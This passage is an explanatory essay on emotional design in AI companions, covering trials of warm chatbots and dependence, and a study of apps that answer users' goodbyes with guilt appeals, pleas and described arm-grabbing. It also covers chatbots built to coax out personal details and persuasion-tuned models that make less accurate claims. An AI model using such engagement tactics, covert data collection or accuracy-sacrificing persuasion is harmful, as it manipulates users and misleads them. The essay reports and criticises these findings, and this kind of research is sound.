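The other problem is a misprint. The revised version of the paper gives the gain from political conversations as 0.09 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate should be in the middle of the interval, which is 0.165. The other version gives the same interval with an estimate of 0.16, so probably the estimate was changed between versions and the interval was not. The gain is fairly clear if 0.16 is right, but if 0.09 is right and the interval should be equally wide, it would run from about 0.005 to 0.175, and the gain could be close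 to zero.

### One person in 23

Averages can't show whether liking and wanting diverged in the same people, so Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in both over the month. In about 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team calls a sign that dependency is forming. Warm AI increased the odds of this pattern by 28% compared with cold AI.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 21% of people show the pattern with a cold AI, their odds are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 with a warm AI, which equals 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or 25.4% of people. That is 4.4 percentage points higher, or about one extra person for every 23 who use a warm AI (1 ÷ 0.044). The other version of the paper gives one extra person in 20 for warmth alone, and one in 12 when it compares a warm AI for emotional topics with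 a cold one for politics.

Epidemiologists call this figure the "number needed to harm", but here the harm is only a pattern in people's answers. The count depends on the direction of each trend, whatever its size, so someone whose enjoyment fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would qualify. Liking fell in 42.5% of people and wanting rose in 68.2%, so about 29% would show both if the two were unrelated. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tend to move together.

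Still, the randomised comparison suggests that warmth makes the pattern more common. When the team measured how far wanting outpaced liking, instead of counting the people who showed the pattern, the companion-like conditions differed from the others by 0.44 to 0.65 SD, a moderate difference.

### Is "dependence" the right word?

People with an addiction typically crave something, struggle to control their use and continue despite harm. The trial measured something like a mild craving. It couldn't show whether anyone had lost control, because the researchers paid people to talk to the AI every day. It also didn't find that warm AI made people's mental health worse. The warmest AI produced less attachment than a moderately warm one, whereas a larger dose of a drug usually makes people more dependent.

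People can also enjoy something less but still miss it without being addicted, and companion apps may not be especially habit-forming. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, far more people kept playing the word games afterwards than kept using Replika.

Other measures require a stronger reaction than mild sadness at the end of a week's conversations. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) introduces a scale whose items include feeling sad and anxious for fear of losing the emotional connection with an AI.

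Psychologists disagree about whether these bonds even count as attachment. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that they do, because companion users show all four established signs of attachment: they stay close to the AI, are distressed when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it in the rest of their lives. De Freitas admits that the evidence for the last sign is the weakest.

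The evidence for distress is stronger. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users' Reddit posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes this reaction as grief. De Freitas also reports that Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and expected to mourn only a pet more. They felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people in their lives.

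A more sceptical review of 12 studies, described by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) proposes classifying a bond as attachment only if the person seeks contact, is distressed by separation, considers the relationship important and keeps it up after the novelty has gone. By that standard, a month of conversations that participants are paid to have can't establish attachment, because they don't have to seek the AI out.

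These views conflict less than they seem, because De Freitas draws mostly on people who chose a companion app, while Kirk and colleagues studied a cross-section of the public. Serious distress may also be rare but intense. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analyses conversations with AI companions for signs of unhealthy reliance. Distress about attachment appeared in two transcripts, 2.8% of those in that part of the analysis, but 27 times across those two. An average over 2,000 people could easily miss such cases.

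The trial may also understate the effects of current products. Llama 3.1 was released in 2024 and was much smaller than the leading systems even when the trial took place. Participants also had only a few minutes with it each weekday, while people can talk to a companion app all night.

### Does memory deepen the bond?

So far, the evidence suggests that an AI's memory of personal details, such as a user's sister or job interview, matters less than one might expect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 84% of people whose AI had a memory noticed that it was personalised, but memory had no effect on how much they liked it or on their emotional and social health. Memory did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (by 3 points out of 100), though warmth had a much larger effect (14 points). People also tended to think that a warm AI was personalised when it wasn't,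 so warmth may create some of the same impression as memory.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation more directly. For five days, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model had either a memory of earlier sessions, a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, or no information about them. People felt closer to the model each day, but at much the same rate in all three groups, so repetition seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

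This rise in closeness may be consistent with Kirk and colleagues' finding that people felt less understood each week. Five days may be too short for the novelty to wear off, and people can feel closer to someone without feeling better understood.

Memory affected behaviour a little. People in all three groups revealed more about themselves as the days went on, but the increase was steeper when the model remembered them. They didn't report disclosing more, so they may not have noticed. Akbulut and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and average disclosure did not differ significantly between the groups.

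More worryingly, after five days, participants whose model had a memory, and those whose model knew nothing about them, had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose model had the questionnaire did not show the same decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a file of facts seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a human adviser. This explanation is a guess, and the decline might have a cause other than AI, because the study had no group without it.

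### Who is most at risk?

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who already used AI heavily were 11 points sadder when conversations ended than people who rarely or never used it. They were also 20 points keener on AI company in future. Religious people and those who had liked the idea of a warm AI from the start also became more attached. People with poorer social health found the AI less engaging than others did, but wanted more AI company afterwards. This fits the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, and suggests they may do so even when they don't especially enjoy them.

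However, the trial found no clear evidence that warm, emotional conversations affected any of these groups more than other people. The researchers ran 104 tests for such differences, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Heavy users may become more attached to any AI, warm or cold. But differences in how warmth affects each group are hard to detect, so the trial doesn't rule them out.

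Loneliness may matter more among people who have chosen an AI companion. Liu and colleagues surveyed 666 Chinese adults, most of whom used AI for romance, emotional support or company. People who found their AI more human-like scored higher on problematic dependence, partly because talking to it left them feeling more connected, capable and free to be themselves. The link between these feelings and dependence was stronger among lonely people and among people who worried about being abandoned.

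A single survey can't show that human-like design caused the dependence, since people may come to see an AI as human because they depend on it. Some of the link also comes from overlap between the questions. Agreeing that the AI can understand one's emotions counted towards human-likeness, while agreeing that it "really understands me as a person" counted towards dependence. When Liu and colleagues looked only at the 583 people who mainly used one of five named companion apps, loneliness no longer made a significant difference.

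## When does emotional design become manipulation?

Emotional design becomes manipulation when it influences people by means that have little to do with their reasons for acting. The clearest case is an AI companion that pleads with its user not to leave. Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation, but on most of their accounts that plea is unacceptable, while a guide may be warm with someone who asked for its help. Many other cases depend on why a system uses a particular emotion, which users usually can't see.

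### Saying goodbye to a companion

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examines how companion apps respond when users try to leave. Nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps said goodbye before closing the app, which gave the app a chance to reply. To study such replies, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges on each of six apps, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies per app and judged whether each was manipulative.

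The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, the wellbeing app, had none. The average was 37% for the first five apps and 31% for all six. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 37% as the rate across all 1,200 farewells.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the AI would suffer, pressed the user with questions, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, the companion described physically holding the user back, and a few replies ignored the goodbye.

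Some of these judgements are debatable. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a user may want the drama of a jealous lover who grabs their arm. The finding of no manipulation on Flourish also calls for caution because De Freitas has ties to the company behind it.

The team then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with the companion Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an invented app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

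| Jessie's reply to a goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says it is too soon to leave | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

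The paper's headline finding is that manipulative farewells increase engagement up to 14-fold. The ratio is so large because people sent almost no messages after a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic kept people in the conversation for an extra 82 seconds on average.

### Why people stayed

Participants also rated their curiosity, anger, guilt and expected enjoyment just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear "one more thing". Anger was associated with sending more messages but not with staying longer, which fits people sending a quick complaint. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra engagement. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left expected enjoyment unchanged. The promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

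De Freitas and colleagues treat the lack of extra enjoyment as a sign of manipulation. This argument is weak because people have good reasons to stay in a conversation that isn't fun, and will naturally ask when a friend says they have one more thing to say. A better objection is that the reply falsely implied Jessie had something in particular to add, when the researchers had scripted the line in advance.

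Many people also stayed out of politeness, and their replies gave the app another message to answer. The team read 250 conversations in which the user replied at least once after saying they were leaving. In 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were courteous about it, even when Jessie's messages were clingy.

Guilt might matter more to someone who has known a companion for months. In a later paper, De Freitas argues that pleas like "I need you" engage people's urge to care for others as well as their wish for comfort, so leaving means losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be in need. He predicts that such pleas will work better on more attached users, and suspects that older people who have lost the relatives or pets they looked after may be especially vulnerable. The farewell experiments can't test whether attachment strengthens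 the effect, because their participants had only just met Jessie.

### The incentive to keep people talking

Companion apps typically make their money from engagement. De Freitas and colleagues describe sessions as long as those on gaming platforms, but also a high rate of users quitting for good. Developers also measure success in ways that reward long conversations. Microsoft's companion XiaoIce, which has reached more than 660 million users, tracked the number of turns per session, according to Li and colleagues. Any reply that delays a user's goodbye raises that number.

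An app can end up pleading with users to stay without any employee deciding that it should. Suppose a company tests two farewell messages on 10,000 users each, keeps the one that holds people longer, and repeats this every week. Within a few months, its companion could be begging users not to leave. The farewell study couldn't establish whether the replies it found came from this kind of optimisation, from developers' instructions or from a side effect of training.

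Judging by the table, fear of losing customers would only partly restrain companies. Grabbing the user's arm raised the intention to quit by 28 points. Promising one more thing kept people longest and did not raise that intention, although people rated the reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked both session length and cancellations would therefore drop the crude tactics but keep this subtler one.

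### What counts as manipulation?

Manipulation is usually distinguished from both rational persuasion and coercion, but it has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes the main proposals. On one view, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. In an influential version by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, it is hidden influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Other philosophers regard manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Rudinow also counts playing on a person's supposed weakness as manipulation.

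Klenk proposes that manipulators are indifferent to reasons, meaning that they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason to act. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he stopped calling this indifference "carelessness" because the word suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan with great care. Manipulators can still care about the other person's good, as a devoted mother does when she manipulates her son into seeing a doctor by making him feel guilty.

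The table applies these accounts to four cases: a companion that pleads, a robot that mirrors people's blinks to make them feel close to it, a fundraising AI that tells true but moving stories, and a guide that warmly leads someone towards compassion at their request.

| Is it manipulation? | Pleading companion | Blinking robot | Fundraiser | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless people know | Only if it hides how it chose the story | No |
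| Trickery | Yes | Perhaps | Only if the story misleads | No, if it is honest |
| Playing on weakness | Yes | Perhaps | Depends on the donor | Depends on the user |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the aim is to keep people | Yes, if the aim is only closeness | Depends why it chose the story | No, if the exercises give real reasons |

The hidden-influence account has trouble explaining why "Please don't leave" is manipulative, since the plea is made openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection about nagging and guilt trips, which people recognise and still call manipulative. The trickery account explains the plea better, because if the program feels no loss, guilt about leaving it doesn't fit the facts.

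In the Loving AI pilot, the robot Sophia mirrored people's blinks, a hidden but gentle form of influence. People also imitate each other without noticing, but usually as a by-product of paying attention, whereas Sophia's mirroring was meant to build a connection. Even deliberate efforts to be liked can be acceptable, such as dressing well for a first date. The mirroring may be harmless if it helps someone settle into a meditation they agreed to. It is more worrying if they then take the robot's advice about money because it feels like an old friend.

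A moving story can be a good reason to give. The donation matters because a child is suffering, and a donor who feels nothing may have failed to understand that. The story becomes misleading if the fundraiser picks a child whose treatment cost £20 when most treatments cost £2,000, even if every sentence is true. On Klenk's account, two fundraisers could tell the same story and only one be manipulating donors, because that fundraiser chose it to raise the most money rather than to show what the money does.

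The user's consent to the guide covers only what she agreed to. Suppose she wants to be more patient with her brother, and the guide asks her to imagine his day at work. That gives her a reason to be patient. If the guide shames her whenever she misses a session, it is manipulating her towards a goal she chose herself. Such manipulation might sometimes be justified, as it might be to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner, but an honest method would be better if one were available.

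Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will fit every case. In *Online manipulation* (2022), Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly where a mountain begins.

### Can software manipulate without intending to?

The philosopher Marcia Baron points out that "I'm sorry I manipulated you, I didn't realise" is an odd apology, because people normally assume that manipulators know what they are after. If manipulation requires intention and software has none, a companion chatbot that pleads with its user might only be a tool that nobody used to manipulate anyone.

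*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests looking for influence that is not accidental, even if nobody intended it. If a companion pleads because pleading lengthens sessions, it is no accident that users stay. Another option is to hold designers responsible for not taking enough care. Both seem better than excusing the company, especially once researchers have published what its product does.

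### Drawing out private information

Warmth can also lead people to reveal more than they otherwise would. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers instructed chatbots to collect details such as users' names, ages and jobs. People found blunt requests irrelevant or too direct. A chatbot that used friendly give and take was the most successful overall, and seemed less risky to people than the blunt ones. They were no more likely to give false information to it than to a harmless chatbot.

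That chatbot's purpose was hidden, so it would be unacceptable under every account above. Ordinary assistants are a harder case, because people may confide in them without anyone having planned it. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Almost all said they shared more when it seemed empathic, including details of grief and trauma. One said, "I think you let down your boundaries a little easier." Most did nothing to protect their privacy.

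The users didn't have to believe the AI cared about them to confide in it. Most thought it couldn't share their feelings or feel real concern, and for some this made confiding easier, because a program wouldn't embarrass them. Reminding users that the listener is a machine may therefore do little to protect their privacy. A few also assumed that an empathic chatbot would guard their information better. A caring tone isn't evidence that it will, so the design can mislead people without making a false statement.

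Empathy could also put people off. Two participants felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with their frustration instead of fixing the problem. These interviews show how people understand their own behaviour, but they can't measure how much more people disclose because of empathy.

### When persuasion costs accuracy

Manipulation doesn't have to be emotional. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Of the eight strategies they tested, giving people facts and evidence was the most persuasive, ahead of storytelling and appeals to moral values.

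They also had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one that a second model predicted would change the person's mind the most. With open models, this added 2.3 points to a starting persuasive effect of 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

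The false claims were probably a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended more on the number of claims, and models that made many also tended to get more of them wrong. This loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, since training one set of models to copy successful conversations made their claims more accurate without making the models less persuasive.

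Choosing replies by their predicted effect is close to a pure case of Klenk's indifference. A sound argument and a misleading one get the same score if they change minds equally. The experiments covered politics, so they don't show that a fundraising or companion chatbot tuned this way would become less accurate, but the selection method would still not distinguish sound replies from misleading ones.

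### How could researchers test for manipulation?

No single measure would settle whether a design is manipulative, but these accounts suggest several that researchers could use together.

One test is whether the influence survives disclosure. Researchers could tell a random half of users that an app's replies to goodbyes are meant to keep them there, and see whether those users leave sooner. There is some hint that they might, since Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people there when they perceive manipulative intent. But this test would miss open pressure, because a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it. It could also wrongly flag something harmless, like blink-mirroring that merely feels silly once explained.

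Researchers could also ask people a week later whether they are glad the AI influenced them and would want it to do so again. Their answers would be misleading if the AI had changed the standards they judge it by. For example, a man whose chatbot has convinced him that his friends don't understand him may be grateful that it told him so. People may also still resent good advice a week later.

A third measure compares the user's goals, recorded beforehand, with what happened. One such goal might be going to bed by eleven. This would detect an app that serves its owner's goals instead of the user's. It would miss harm to other people and manipulation that moves users towards their own goals. It would also be of little use for judging fundraising, since few people start a conversation wanting to be asked for money.

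Finally, researchers can measure whether a design makes leaving harder by timing how long users take to exit after first saying goodbye, and by checking whether people who planned to quit did so. A good conversation is also hard to leave, so researchers should compare the design with an equally pleasant one that doesn't discourage leaving. This measure would miss the fundraiser and anything that draws people back later, such as Flourish's daily reminders.

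Suppose Ruth tells her AI companion that she wants to be asleep by 11:00. At 10:50 she says goodnight, it says it will be lonely, and she stays until 11:30. She knows the app makes money by keeping her talking, but she feels sorry for it anyway. The next morning she says she's glad she stayed, because it is nice to be needed. Since she knows about the influence and approves of it, only comparing her stated bedtime with the time she left would reveal a problem.

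### The case for warmth

People who are hopeful about emotional AI can fairly reply that all care works partly through emotion. A nurse softens her voice with a frightened patient, and a friend asks "how would you feel if he did that to you?", but neither is manipulating anyone. A rule against influencing people's feelings would rule out most kindness and prevent a guide from teaching compassion.

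A cold chatbot can also hurt people. One of Cao and colleagues' participants, who had asked an AI how to cope with his father's death, thought a chatbot without empathy would probably have upset him more. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent their suicide. These are self-reports, and we can't know what would have happened without the app, but a design that discouraged such people from talking could do serious harm.

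This reply is a good defence of warmth but a poor one of the farewell tactics. The neutral response in the first farewell experiment was kind: "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day." People who received it left promptly. De Freitas proposes keeping the features that support users, such as constant availability and empathic replies, while removing simulated distress and guilt appeals when users try to leave. But if someone's goodbye suggests that they are about to hurt themselves, a companion should try to keep them talking until they can reach help.

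### What does the law forbid?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has the broadest ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Recital 29, regulators don't have to show that a company intended the harm.

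De Freitas and colleagues argue that farewell tactics fit the Act's description of subliminal techniques, but this seems doubtful because users can read the pleas. "Purposefully manipulative" fits better, but an extra minute of chat is hardly significant harm, though months of pleading with an isolated person might be. Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but does not mention loneliness by name.

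In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its staff warned in a 2022 report about designs that impair consumers' autonomy. The FTC has pursued companies that make it hard to leave when money is at stake. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it difficult to cancel. The same month, as part of a study rather than a prosecution, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement and how they check for harm to children.

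In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly for processing users' data without a proper legal basis and failing to verify their ages.

New York's law on AI companions, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Companies must disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation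 can sue.

Neither state law, as enacted, bans a companion from pleading when an adult says goodbye. Reminders that the companion is a machine would not have helped the people in the farewell experiments, because they already knew. An earlier draft of California's bill came closer to addressing the problem by limiting unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion, but legislators removed those limits before the bill passed.
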